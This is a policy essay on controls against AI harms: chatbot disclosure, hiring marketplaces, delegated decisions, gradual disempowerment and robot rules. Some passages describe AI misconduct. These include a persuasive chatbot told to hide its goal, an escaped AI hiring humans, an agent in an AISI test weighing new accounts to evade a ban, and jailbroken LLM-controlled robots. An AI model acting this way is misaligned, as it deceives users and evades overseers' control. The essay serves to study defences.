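Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are talking to an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this kind of disclosure in the week before the requirement took effect. They had 1,500 British adults chat with an AI system that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent AI label, and some saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions.

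Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with one, but by only 6.3 points among people who saw the instructions. The label probably failed because nearly everyone knew without it that they had been talking to a chatbot (at least 98% of each group). *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) also found no significant difference in how persuasive 1,601 Americans found written policy arguments attributed to an AI model, to a human expert or to nobody.

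Disclosing the purpose is therefore the much better rule for political parties and companies. They would have to tell the truth about their instructions, and an auditor could check. Disclosure would also hurt their campaigns, since people who saw the instructions thought worse of the campaign and wanted stronger penalties for it. A fraudster would lie, however, and an AI system with its own aims would have strong reason to do the same.

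A plain AI label could be more useful in hiring than in politics, because workers often can't tell who is offering the job. In the February listings, the site recorded the poster as human in 300 of 303 cases, including all 99 that came through software channels. No one has tested whether workers would ask more questions if they knew software had posted the job.

### Bans, companion chatbots and developers' thresholds

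Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, if this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate clause covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Harm to a third party counts, so the ban could apply to a chatbot that tricks one person into attacking another. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which gives a large company good reason to look for such conversations. The ban will rarely apply to political argument, because a small rise in support for a policy is hard to describe as significant harm.

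Companion-chatbot laws that address vulnerable users took effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require operators to refer users who talk about suicide to crisis services, and to say that the companion is not human when users might be misled. If Google's account is right, Gemini already did both for Gavalas. A reminder that Gemini was not human would not have contradicted his belief anyway, because he thought he was talking to a conscious machine.

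A person stepping in might have done more. The Gavalas family's lawyer says it isn't clear whether the most alarming chats reached Google's human reviewers. In its draft rules on human-like AI services, China's internet regulator proposed that staff take over a conversation when a user speaks of suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026.

Review also has to lead to effective action. O'Brien reports that in June 2025 OpenAI identified a Canadian user's account as furthering violence and considered alerting the police. It banned the account, but she evaded the ban with a second account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people. The ban left her free to try again, just as a customer is when a DNA order is refused but nobody reports it.

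Some developers have set their own thresholds, which are model-level controls. Google DeepMind added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI had tracked persuasion since 2023 but removed it from its framework in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its usage rules instead. Anthropic's policy had no persuasion threshold when Google added its own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, partly fills the gap by requiring them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

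Thresholds at the largest developers can't cover everyone. In a 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at each turn. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download a model of that size and run it on a laptop, where no developer sees the conversations.

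### How free-speech law limits the options

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most persuasion, even when false. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that Congress could not make it a crime merely to lie about having won a military medal. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. Courts would almost certainly strike down a general ban on persuasive chatbots.

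Disclosure rules have a better chance in court. Courts have upheld laws that make political advertisers name their sponsors and companies state plain facts about their products. A rule that made a campaign publish its chatbot's full instructions would require more disclosure than those laws do, and campaigns would probably challenge it as compelled speech. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech at all. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it does.

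Hiring is easier to regulate than persuasion. The First Amendment doesn't protect an offer to pay for a crime, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008. Most of the worrying tasks would look legal to the person doing them, but a legislature can still require a hiring marketplace to identify its customers and keep records, as banks must. Such a rule applies to the transaction regardless of what anyone says in it. European law leaves more room to restrict speech, so this advantage matters mainly in the United States.

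### Looking for a chokepoint

Persuasion has no chokepoint comparable to the DNA supplier, because many companies offer capable models, anyone can run a smaller one privately, and messages can travel through any email account or social network. A filter would have to examine billions of harmless conversations to find a few harmful ones.

Hiring involves far fewer transactions, and each one leaves a record. Like DNA screening, a check on hiring applies at the point where somebody takes on a physical step, and it works equally well against a human criminal who uses AI to recruit. Someone who accepts the actuator version therefore has more reason to support checks on hiring than limits on political chatbots.

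Restricting RentAHuman alone would do little to limit recruitment, because ordinary freelance sites would work nearly as well. RentAHuman did account for 980 of the 981 listings YeckehZaare found when searching it and two rivals. But Mehta and Deshkumar cite older research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as creating fake accounts.

Payments are easier to control. Banks and card companies already have to identify their account holders, and only 13 of the 303 February listings quoted a price in cryptocurrency. A marketplace could refuse any hirer whose money did not come from an identified person or company. An AI system that had escaped its owner's control would then need somebody's account to hire people. A malicious person could still lend it one, but the payments would be traceable to that person.

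At present, identity checks mostly apply to workers rather than to whoever posts the task. In the May snapshot, 30.9% of tasks asked workers to prove who they were, while posters needed only a display name. Requiring posters to prove their identity should cost the marketplace little, though it would drive away some customers who want anonymity for innocent reasons.

Mehta and Deshkumar also propose limits on how fast one account can post, human approval for risky or large jobs, and screening of the listings. For the screening, they wrote seven simple rules that detect, for example, requests to create accounts or to move the conversation elsewhere. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly. This result probably overstates their accuracy, because the researchers wrote the rules after labelling the same listings. Their figures are also slightly inconsistent, since they count 51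 flagged listings as abusive but their six categories of abuse contain only 35. The rules should catch careless abusers, though someone more careful could evade them by rewording the request.

Even good screening of individual listings can miss a harmful plan that is split into ordinary jobs. One worker might be paid to phone a public office and ask when it opens, another to photograph the entrance, and a third to deliver a package. Each worker sees only a harmless job, and a reviewer can connect the jobs only if the marketplace links them to one verified hirer. Similarly, software that checks DNA orders separately may miss a dangerous sequence ordered in short, harmless pieces.

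Identity checks also make reports more effective. Suppose 1% of the people an AI system approaches agree to help. If it can keep asking, it will eventually recruit somebody, after an average of 99 refusals. But if a share r of refusals leads to a report that ends the whole campaign, its chance of recruiting anyone is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99r). That is about 50% if one refusal in a hundred leads to such a report, 9% if one in ten does, and 2% if half do.

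Plans that need more recruits are much more likely to fail. If one refusal in a hundred ends the campaign, a plan that needs five recruits succeeds only about 3% of the time. This calculation expresses Lee's objection about the secret factory in numbers, and it suggests that safeguards should concentrate on harms that need only one or two helpers.

The calculation fails if the system opens another account after a report gets one closed, as the agent in AISI's test considered doing. The system could also hire people to open accounts for it. Eight of the February listings sought workers to create accounts in bulk, and one offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform. Marketplaces should remove those listings first, because every purchased account weakens the checks on all the others.

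Payment checks don't stop people who help for free. Nobody offered the maintainer money, and Gavalas was paying $250 a month for the chatbot. For open-source projects, the best protection is probably a second reviewer whom the project already knows and a rule that new contributors cannot hurry a decision. AISI credits both the maintainer's caution and a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

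## Controls on handing decisions to AI

Delegating official decisions to an AI system gives software physical effects without robots, because people carry out those decisions as part of their normal work. If a system that decides benefit claims for a government finds that a family owes money, a clerk sends the demand and a bank or bailiff collects. Police officers, soldiers and hospital staff also carry out official decisions. The system doesn't have to find these people, pay them or avoid making them suspicious, as it would if it hired strangers. Lee's objection about the secret factory is weak here, because the orders come from the staff's usual employer and resemble those they already follow.

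### Three levels of delegation

An institution can use an AI system in decisions at three levels. The system can give *advice*, which a person weighs with other information before deciding. It can make a *decision with human sign-off*, which takes effect once somebody approves it. Or it can make a *decision without sign-off*, as when a bank's software blocks a suspicious card payment within a second. At these three levels, a benefit office's system might list claims worth checking, draft a refusal for a person to approve, or send a refusal letter automatically.

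Without changing any rule, an office can move from taking advice from software towards letting it make the decisions. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes how this happens, drawing on the long struggle between Chinese emperors and their ministers. An official keeps the formal power to approve, while software picks the documents, summarises the evidence and drafts the decision. If she sees only what the software selected, she cannot easily discover what it left out. A rule that requires only her signature will not reveal that the real choice is now made before the draft reaches her.

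Individuals sometimes give up judgement in a similar way. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the assistant as an authority and apparently followed its scripts for personal decisions word for word. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The problem seemed to grow over time in conversations that users had rated, though the researchers could not say why.

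### How the embodiment argument affects delegation

Faulty software has no aims to pursue through robots, so discounting them does not make it more dangerous. An AI system with its own aims would need people to carry out its instructions if it had no robots, and a role in a large institution could legally give it thousands of them. Anyone who fears such a system and expects it to lack robots should therefore give controls on delegation more weight in absolute terms, as well as relative to other safeguards.

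If autonomous robots are discounted as a threat because AI lacks understanding, controls on handing decisions to AI matter more, because that lack makes errors more likely. A language model that doesn't understand its work will probably do worst in unusual cases, where a caseworker would notice that something was wrong, and its fluent explanation will make the mistake harder to spot.

### How far institutions have gone

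Software already helps to manage most large workforces. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites a 2025 OECD survey in which 90% of American managers said their firm had at least one tool that automates part of management. The figure was 79% in Europe and 40% in Japan. In December 2024, US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI, over twice as many as a year earlier, and marked 227 of them as affecting people's rights or safety.

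These figures count tools, many of which only schedule shifts or sort documents. They don't show how many decisions take effect without a person's judgement, the number that matters most here. Agencies and large firms could publish that number fairly cheaply, since their systems already record who approved what.

### Two failures that predate current AI

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose somebody earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the computer wrongly registers undeclared income in the fortnights when they earned nothing. The claimant then had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

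Staff had checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year, but after automation the department sent up to 20,000 letters a week. It claimed more than A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million before the government conceded in court that averaging alone could not prove a debt. In July 2023, a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel".

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to choose which childcare benefit claims to check, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials reviewed the claims with high risk scores, but according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), they did not learn why the scores were high. The authority wrongly accused more than 25,000 parents of fraud and often demanded tens of thousands of euros from them. The government resigned over the affair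 in January 2021.

Neither case involved a language model, and Robodebt's central error was a division that a clerk could have done by hand. A current model might have noticed the mistake if shown the payslips. People also caused much of the harm. Dutch officials enforced a rule that made parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error, and Australian officials continued averaging after lawyers had warned them about it. But the cases show that delegation can harm hundreds of thousands of people even when nobody intends it and the software has no aims. Each failure stayed within one agency in one country. If many agencies relied on the same few AI models, one flaw could affect all of them at once.

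### Gradual disempowerment

The most extreme concern about delegation is that people could gradually lose power without a takeover or even a serious malfunction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but mainly because these institutions need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A state that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

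If AI systems do people's work better and more cheaply, firms and governments will need people less. Firms that insist on human decisions lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to countries that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. They also expect these problems to reinforce each other. For example, if a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their wages, those people depend on a government that no longer needs them. This could happen even if each AI system does what its user asks, so making individual systems obedient would not prevent it.

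*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that people will still own the companies and machines. If wages disappear, the income goes to those owners, and governments can tax whatever the AI systems earn. A few people would then probably hold most of the power, which is bad but different from everyone losing it. The rough guess given there is that complete disempowerment by well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that works against people's interests.

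Ownership and high office may protect their holders less than this suggests. British officials, for example, collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their case is a poor model for a change that nobody notices. The people running leading states and AI companies would also have strong reasons to resist, and could use truthful AI advisers to see what was coming. According to the critical notes, it is hard to imagine how such a small group would fail to coordinate.

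Another objection in the notes is that handing decisions to AI could be a great improvement, because human officials are often selfish, biased or incompetent. This is a good objection for someone who expects AI systems to be wise and well-intentioned. Someone who holds the cognitive version cannot use it, because they believe the systems understand nothing about the people they would govern.

A sociological objection is that people will notice and fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that in gradual scenarios every feedback makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce strikes, protests and new laws. California's law on firing, described below, came partly from such resistance, since the state's union federation sponsored it. Robodebt also ended because claimants, lawyers and journalists kept challenging it, but that took about four years.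 Kulveit and colleagues' strongest answer is that AI could weaken these protections too, for example by letting a government predict and break up protests.

The actuator version also gives a reason to put less weight on these controls. If robots remain clumsy, states will still need human police and soldiers, who can refuse orders, and economies will still need nurses and electricians, who can strike. The most extreme form of disempowerment therefore depends on capable robots. If it accounted for 40% of the harm from delegation, a 90% discount on robots would cut delegation's weight in the allocation example from 15 to 9.6. The other 60% would be unaffected because it includes harms that don't require robots, such as an office wrongly stopping people's benefits.

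Experts take the risk seriously but disagree about its size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, has a risk category that includes handing key decisions to AI. One anonymous participant estimated a 10% chance of catastrophe if current practice continues and a 5% chance with cheap, practical safeguards. This is only one person's guess, but halving such a risk would justify a lot of inconvenience.

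### Decisions reserved to people

The simplest control is a list of decisions that AI may not make. Nuclear launch is the least controversial entry. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Congress wrote a similar principle into US defence law the next month. Neither the agreement nor the law covers conventional weapons that choose their own targets.

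Reserving the launch decision for a person would not help much if that person had to rely on a machine's account of events. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. An officer briefed only by an AI system that had already combined the satellite and radar data would have no second source to check and no reason to doubt the report.

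California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, according to The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026). If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result using the underlying data or other evidence, such as witness interviews or the employee's work. The employer cannot use output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employee gets a written notice and can ask for a description of the data.

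Of the three levels, the law bans firing without sign-off, sets a standard for sign-off and leaves advice unregulated. Employers may try to describe everything as advice because the law never defines "primarily relies". The law is also much narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed in 2025. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here!* (2026) notes that the earlier bill covered hiring, promotions and job assignments, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. An algorithm could therefore keep cutting a worker's shifts, and do much the same damage as a dismissal, without triggering the law.

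European courts have already dealt with similar evasions. EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to have important decisions about them made solely by automated means. In 2023, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same year, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's human review of some driver dismissals was little more than symbolic. California's courts could take the same approach to "primarily relies", but employers will not know until a court rules on it.

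Rules that reserve decisions for humans are also spreading by profession. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes a second new California law, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement. Such rules suit serious, fairly rare decisions. An employer can take an hour to consider each dismissal, but a bank can't do that for every card payment.

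### The EU's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, credit, public benefits, policing and asylum. Developers must build these systems so that a person can understand their limits, interpret their output, overrule them and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the training, authority and support to do it. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

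These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The data protection right still applies, but it mainly concerns decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so for now it does little to make sign-off effective. The delay gives companies time to prepare, but also more time to build their procedures around automated decisions, which will make those decisions harder to change.

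### Why sign-off often fails

Suppose a benefit agency's AI system makes 10,000 decisions a day, and 20 reviewers must approve them. Working eight hours without a break, the reviewers have about 58 seconds per decision. That is enough to read a summary, but not to open the file, check the income records and phone the claimant. If they review only the riskiest 5%, they have 500 decisions a day and about 19 minutes for each. Giving every decision 19 minutes would take 400 reviewers.

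Whether reviewing fewer decisions catches more errors depends on how well the agency can predict which decisions are wrong. In the table, which uses invented percentages, 2% of decisions are wrong, or 200 a day. Reviewers catch 20% of the errors in the decisions they review if they spend 58 seconds on each, and 80% if they spend 19 minutes.

| What the reviewers check | Time for each | Share of all errors in the checked group | Errors caught per day |
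|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 decisions | 58 seconds | 100% | 40 |
| 500 chosen at random | 19 minutes | 5% | 8 |
| The riskiest 500, with a weak ranking | 19 minutes | 25% | 40 |
| The riskiest 500, with a good ranking | 19 minutes | 60% | 96 |

Under these assumptions, selective review is better only if the riskiest 5% of decisions contain more than a quarter of the errors. A ranking based on the AI system's own confidence may not capture that many, because the system will sometimes assign high confidence to wrong decisions. Ranking by the harm an error would cause is safer, since a refusal that could wrongly deny a family its only income warrants a 19-minute review even when the system's confidence is high.

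Research on human overseers suggests that 20% may not be too pessimistic for a hurried check. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy among very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Both groups made these errors even though they were trained specialists with the image in front of them.

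Reviewers are especially likely to miss rare errors. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in images that resembled airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. As an AI system improves, its reviewers see fewer mistakes and will probably miss a larger fraction of them. The total harm may still fall, but an agency should not count on reviewers to catch the errors that remain.

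Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with AI help did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of people or AI alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of it when the AI was better. Human sign-off is therefore most useful when the reviewer has information the system lacks, such as what a claimant said on the phone.

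Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in 2022 and concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight that the policies required. He also argued that oversight rules can make things worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt flawed systems. The Dutch case fits this argument because the tax authority could say that an official had reviewed each high-risk claim. A better rule would require an agency to show, before it uses a system, that its reviewers catch errors planted among real cases. If they catch few, the agency is in effect making decisions without sign-off and should meet the stricter standards for that level.

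### Limits that don't depend on a reviewer's attention

Some controls work without close supervision. A company can let an AI agent pay invoices of up to €500 each and no more than €20,000 a day in total. A fault that repeats 10,000 times in one day could cost €5 million with only the first limit, but no more than €20,000 with both. The daily limit should cover all the company's agents together, or a hundred agents could each spend €20,000. These limits work whether or not the system understands money, so they are useful to people who disagree about whether machines understand.

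The same idea works for decisions that do not involve spending. An agency can set its software to stop if it issues more than twice the usual number of refusals or debt notices in a week. Australia's Robodebt scheme increased the number of cases roughly fiftyfold, so such a limit would have stopped it almost immediately. Officials could have raised the limit, but someone would have had to sign for the change and explain the sudden rise in debtors.

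Outside auditors can look for errors that an institution has reasons to ignore. They need a random sample of decisions, the records behind them and the freedom to publish their findings. In 2017, a member of Australia's appeals tribunal ruled that several Robodebt debts had no legal basis. The department did not appeal, which kept the rulings from drawing wider attention, and it continued to send debt letters. An agency could similarly ignore an audit that no one else sees. According to ITPro, California has set up a register of AI auditors. The register may help agencies find qualified auditors, but it does not make anyone act on their findings.

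Institutions can also delay the moment when a decision becomes hard to undo. A benefit agency might wait 28 days before collecting a debt and keep paying people during an appeal. This costs money, because some debtors will spend what they owe, but it allows many errors to be corrected before people lose money. Refunds come too late for some people. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after receiving Robodebt demands.

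Overruling or replacing an AI system also requires people who still know how to do its work. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) compares this to democracy, where citizens can safely leave lawmaking to representatives as long as enough citizens can still understand, criticise and replace them. Similarly, not everyone affected by an AI system has to be an expert on it, but some people must be able to interpret and challenge it.

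Early evidence suggests that skills fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. But these doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, and a caseworker who only approves drafts gets even less practice.

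An agency can preserve its staff's skills by having them decide some cases without seeing the AI's answer. In the example above, 100 such cases a day at 19 minutes each would take four of the 20 reviewers. Comparing the two sets of decisions would also show whether the system was getting worse. A benefit agency has no competitors and could start immediately, but private firms may need a legal requirement, because competitors that skip this will have lower costs. Kulveit and colleagues expect oversight rules and limits on AI's autonomy to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because the more money a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it.

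## Rules for robots and what they still protect against

The actuator version of the embodiment argument most directly weakens the case for spending on robot rules. How much less these rules matter depends on how long robots stay clumsy and how much harm a clumsy robot can do.

### Why robots may stay clumsy

Tesla and Figure, two American makers of humanoid robots, said in 2025 that they would teach their machines manual work mainly from videos of people doing it. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that this will fail because video doesn't record touch.

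Computers learned to transcribe speech, label images and write prose from huge collections of examples, and robot companies expect robots to learn to use their hands the same way. Brooks points out that in all three cases engineers first put the data into a form suited to human senses or human language. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep calls intelligible. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, because people have never had a way to record, send and replay it.

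Human hands depend heavily on this missing information. Their hairless skin has about 17,000 pressure receptors, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, her fingertips are anaesthetised, and she fumbles repeatedly and takes about four times as long. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036".

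The videos support a weaker conclusion than that forecast. The woman did light the match, and she had relied on touch all her life, whereas a machine would learn without it from the start. One of Brooks's readers suggested that other sensors could make up for touch. Brooks did not object, and said he was criticizing the plan to use only ordinary cameras.

Another reader cited language models as an awkward precedent. By Brooks's own account, researchers had expected language to need grounding in the physical world, but the models did well without it. Enough video might similarly make up for missing touch. The reader also gave the best reply, that language models had the whole internet to learn from, while no comparable record of skilled hand movements exists.

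### What humanoid robots do now

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments vary by a factor of two. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up nearly 300% on a year earlier. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) also gives a rival count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's total above 40,000. Companies also disagree about which robots to count, and Unitree, the second-largest maker, objects to its rival Agibot including robots on wheels.

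Most of these robots do little physical work. El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown: 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and producing training data for other robots, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 3,900 of the 22,000, while the world's factories install more than half a million conventional industrial robots a year.

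New machines also spread slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls hearing a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a motorway near Munich. Nearly forty years later, the leading American robotaxi company has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco.

In April 2026, a humanoid built by the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record. The previous year's winner took about two hours and 40 minutes. Legs, motors and batteries have clearly improved quickly. But the race didn't test whether the robots could handle objects, they had their own lane, and many teams steered theirs by remote control. Videos of robots doing housework can mislead more, because they seem to show robots using their hands well. Brooks calls these videos "humanoid theater", filmed on sets with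 wide, clear walkways and no people around.

### Evidence that robots are improving faster

Some makers are producing more than they planned. Counterpoint reports that UBTECH raised its 2026 target for one range of robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000. Agibot made its second 5,000 robots in three months, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. IDC (2026), a market research firm, forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 robots in 2030, roughly ten times Counterpoint's projection for 2026.

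There is less evidence on robots' hands, but it is not negligible. International Business Times reports that Figure's robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. That is about 72 parts an hour at one repetitive task, over 11 months. Figure is one of the firms Brooks criticised for relying on video, but its newer model has fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, so it can now collect some touch data.

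Benjie Holson, a roboticist who works with Brooks, has proposed a harder test of 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. In December 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence said that its robots, which have simple grippers instead of human-like fingers, had done several of them. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that useful skill may not require a human-like hand.

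Counterpoint also reports that robot makers are combining control software with *world models*, which predict how a scene will change as the robot acts. It says the combination helps robots handle new tasks with few or no examples, but gives no test results.

This evidence mostly concerns when robots might become a threat. Robots with general manual skill don't exist yet, so discounting the threat is reasonable today, but less so for a rule that will take five years to come into force.

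### What the discount removes and what it leaves

If Brooks is right, no AI system will command an army of humanoid soldiers in the next decade, or have the robotic infrastructure it would need to outlast humanity. That would rule out the largest harms AI could cause through robots, but leave four that need little or no dexterity: injuries, hijacking, surveillance and armed drones.

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. Today's humanoids lack the springiness that lets human legs almost walk by themselves. When a robot starts to tip, powerful motors pump energy into its legs to restore balance. If it falls anyway, its legs still have that energy and can hit anyone nearby with great force.

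Size makes this much worse. Doubling a robot's length, width and height multiplies its mass by eight, so a leg moving at the same speed carries eight times the energy. Brooks uses this figure, but a fall releases 16 times as much energy because the larger robot's weight also drops twice as far. Makers can reduce the difference with lighter parts. Tesla's Optimus is 1.73 metres tall and weighs about 57 kilograms, according to International Business Times. A robot of that weight can still break bones if it falls on somebody.

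An attacker needs only a software flaw to hijack a robot. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* summarises incidents that the US government cited in July 2026. One flaw gave outsiders access to the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots. Another let an attacker take over a humanoid and scan for others nearby, so an attack might have spread from robot to robot. A hijacked household robot may be too weak to hurt anyone, but an attacker can still use it to spy on the household. As robots get stronger, the same flaws will become more dangerous.

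Armed drones are a clear exception to the embodiment bottleneck. A drone that flies to a target and explodes doesn't need to grip anything, climb stairs or open a door. Ukraine alone made more than two million drones in 2024, over 40 times the number of humanoids that Counterpoint expects manufacturers to ship worldwide in 2026. People steered most of them remotely. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but not in large numbers.

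The allocation example earlier cut the robot weight from 30 to 3. Suppose armed drones account for 10 of the original 30 points, again an invented figure. If the drones get no discount and the other 20 points are discounted by 90%, the robot route keeps a weight of 12 and gets about 15% of a fixed budget instead of 4%. Drones should still get some discount when the threat is a hostile AI, because unlike a human commander, it would not already have people to arm and launch them. It would need to find those people or take over a fleet that soldiers had already prepared.

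### Safety rules for civilian robots

The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, requires makers and installers to identify hazards and protect workers from them. Companies can keep people away with fences or sensors, or limit the robot's speed and force so that contact doesn't injure anyone. Standards are voluntary in principle, but customers, insurers and regulators often expect companies to follow them.

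These methods don't transfer easily to two-legged robots. An emergency stop makes a fixed arm safer by cutting its power, but a walking robot without power falls over. The International Organization for Standardization is therefore developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

For now, companies can put humanoids in a fenced work area. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, expected that within 24 months, by about September 2027, a robot would be able to leave that area safely. Brooks doubted it would happen that soon.

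From 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will require makers to protect safety functions against tampering and log changes to safety software. Someone must be able to stop a self-driving machine remotely. An independent body must assess certain machines in which a self-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting people. A robot that learns to pack boxes but relies on conventional software to avoid people may not need that assessment. The regulation does not cover weapons.

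The United States has mainly restricted robots based on where they are made. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission blocked new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market. The ban covers almost any connected ground robot over 2 kilograms that can sense its surroundings, including robot vacuum cleaners. Fixed industrial arms are exempt, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews, and a separate ban from December 2025 covers drones. Companies can keep selling models that are already authorised, and can send them security updates until 2029 (Paganini, 2026, *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*).

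The ban may reduce the risk that a foreign government takes over robots in American homes and factories. But American companies can make the same programming mistakes as Chinese ones, and the ban does not require American companies to test for them. Security requirements for every robot sold would protect more people.

In *Embodied AI*, a 2025 paper at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, Perlo, Robey and colleagues propose mandatory testing and certification, more safety research, clearer liability, industry standards until laws are passed, and plans for the economic and social effects of robots. A robot that keeps learning may act differently months after it passes a test, and their review of US, EU and UK policy found that existing rules suit such machines less well than those with fixed behaviour.

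Discounting robots as a threat weakens the case for some of these proposals much more than others. Preparing for robots to replace most manual workers can wait longer if Brooks is right about robots' dexterity. Testing is still useful because even a clumsy robot can knock somebody over. Perlo and colleagues also cite research in which people tricked robots controlled by language models into ignoring their safety instructions and doing dangerous things, such as deliberately colliding with people or objects. A certifier could try the same tricks before a robot goes on sale, just as NIST will try to get past DNA suppliers' screening.

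Clearer liability rules would help with injuries that testing misses. If a hospital robot falls on a patient, the cause may be the motors, the control software, an update or the hospital's decision to use it on a crowded ward. Without clear rules, each company involved has some reason to leave precautions to the others.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use.

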